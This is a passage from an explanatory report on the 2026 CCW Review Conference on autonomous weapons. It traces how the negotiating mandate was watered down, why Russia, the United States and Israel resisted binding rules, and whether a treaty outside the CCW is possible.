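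The laser ban also dealt with a purpose-built device, which an inspector might recognise. Destroying stocks, as the mine treaty requires, would be less effective against drones, because armies could load software for hunting people onto drones they kept for other uses.

Both precedents also bear on how much a treaty should cover. In 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, warned against an instrument that covered some autonomous weapons and left others unregulated. It said states had refused such a compromise on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. This is only partly true of mines. The 1997 treaty did not cover anti-vehicle mines, and that limit probably helped armies accept it. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with looser rules for other autonomous weapons, would follow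 the same pattern.

### The September report and the General Assembly

The CCW's expert group met in Geneva the week after the appeal. On 4 September it adopted its final report by consensus, ending three years of work under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. At a later preparatory meeting, the chair praised the group for agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations transcript.

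Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the same report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries. Løvold wants a treaty, and the article reflects that. But the two descriptions of the report are compatible, because a group tends to agree on whatever its least willing member can accept when any member can block the text.

The ICRC (2026) had asked governments in June to use the October meeting of the General Assembly's disarmament committee to reaffirm that negotiations were urgent. *Why have UN efforts to regulate ‘killer robots’ stalled?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that nearly 100 countries agreed, also in June, on the importance of adopting binding rules swiftly, but it does not name the forum where they agreed.

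The General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can veto a resolution there. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. Such a vote shows what most governments want, but it can't bind the others or open negotiations in the CCW.

### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The August appeal had called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to the Associated Press. The CCW's 128 member states instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding.

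Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the conference in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that states never formally adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. They spent the week in informal talks, which let them work around Russia's objection.

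Most states began the week supporting a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members, though some of those "open to" negotiating may have little enthusiasm for it.

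Løvold describes how the text then shrank. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Friday afternoon's draft included a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Around two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the text no longer described it as binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres and Spoljaric had used in August to describe what they wanted, had been removed.

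A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The wording of the mandates has moved toward a treaty in small steps, two or three years apart. In 2021 states told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The ICRC called the decisions of that year's Review Conference "missed opportunities". In 2023 states asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and now they have asked for the instrument itself.

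The verb in the mandate may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal led by Russia, and the result was a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate required a convention. The autonomous weapons mandate does not, and any single state can still prevent the result from being binding in 2028.

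The CCW's record gives little reason for optimism. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. CCW members did agree on a protocol in 2003, but it mainly covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not ban or restrict any weapon.

### Why Russia, the United States and Israel resisted

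Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. At the conference it also cited a 2024 working paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A Russian diplomat was blunter in 2023, saying that for many delegations the priority was human control, but for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

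Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a tactic, and it may have been. But if the statement was true, no evidence or argument presented that week could have changed Russia's vote.

The United States proposed five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines. Its diplomats can argue that a treaty the main military powers refuse to sign would restrain nobody, and that guidelines can keep up with changing technology. Their case would be stronger if the United States consistently backed voluntary agreements. It endorsed a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but Hiebert writes that it refused to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Spain, as did China, Israel and Russia. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

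In August the Pentagon was also revising its own policy, directive 3000.09, which requires reviews but does not ban autonomous weapons that attack people. A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would therefore restrict the United States more than its own rules do. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and in a January 2026 memo he called for "eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military use of AI.

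In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The memo and the new command both suggest that the revised directive is more likely to speed up the reviews than to add a prohibition, though neither settles what the directive will require.

Israel also opposed binding rules. In earlier rounds of the talks, it had argued that existing law was sufficient and that greater autonomy might spare civilians by making attacks more precise. The roboticist made the same argument, but Israel would expect to use the weapons itself.

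Other governments were reluctant as well. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Because Russia was blocking everything, these governments never had to say whether they would have accepted a treaty, so it is hard to know how much would have changed if Russia had given way.

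### Whether the Ukrainian cases mattered

In their accounts of the conference, Løvold, Jurist and NPR mention no delegate who cited the Bakhmut test or the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors, so some may have raised them there.

Campaigners went further, saying that armies had already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza, Stanciuc reports. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", on the battlefield. Her wording is broad enough to include Lavender and Maven, and it applies even if no machine has chosen a victim. NPR's own report disagreed with those who say the line has been crossed, saying that humans remain "in control for now", if very remotely.

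Neither case would probably have helped much against Russia's main argument. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was probably already illegal, so a lawyer could cite it as proof that existing law covers such weapons and that the problem is a government that ignores the law. The attack is therefore rather weak evidence for a new rule, even though its victims are the most sympathetic.

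The Bakhmut test is better evidence for a new treaty, because existing law may not forbid an attack that kills only enemy soldiers. But the account is second-hand, and the unit was Ukrainian. European governments that want a treaty are also helping Ukraine fight, so they were probably reluctant to accuse it in front of the Russian delegation.

The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cases could matter more during the next two years. Experts drafting an instrument will need to decide, for example, whether choosing an area and a type of target leaves enough human control. They can test a draft against these cases even if nobody ever confirms every detail, because a clause isn't ready if it is unclear whether it covers them.

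### How the UN and the Red Cross now describe the line

The August appeal described how close autonomous weapons were to the red line, and news agencies read it as a prediction. A Reuters report in The Standard took it to mean that weapons able to kill people without human involvement "could soon be used in conflicts".

The ICRC's titles for Spoljaric's two November statements express demands and do not repeat "dangerously close", though titles are too short to show whether Spoljaric has dropped the phrase. In the title of the 12 November statement, made four days before the conference, Spoljaric calls on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". In the title of the 24 November speech to the Security Council, Spoljaric insists that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

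The red line itself survived and was still stated as a rule, as it had been in the 2023 appeal. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "a moral red line that we cannot cross" and that better technology would not fix the problem.

Guterres's language can be read for or against the claim. In a video message to the conference, the Secretary-General urged states to "prevent the use and spread of these merciless weapons". This wording suggests that somebody already has the weapons but that nobody has used them yet. At the Security Council debate on 24 November, Guterres said that killer robots "must have no place in our future", according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

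### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is an even closer precedent than the mine ban. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference failed to open negotiations on such a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, and they agreed on one within two years. Rauf told Deen that a similar "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons would depend on whether the next two years of talks produce anything, and on whether the treaty's supporters have the will to act.

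Russia could not veto such a treaty, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out of it. Supporters reply that a ban can influence countries that never join it. The United States remained outside the mine treaty but hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

Countries that do join a ban are just as uncertain to keep to it in a war. Ukraine was a party to the mine treaty when Russia invaded. In 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, because Russia was using mines and was not bound by any such ban. If Ukraine signed a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could make the same argument about drones.
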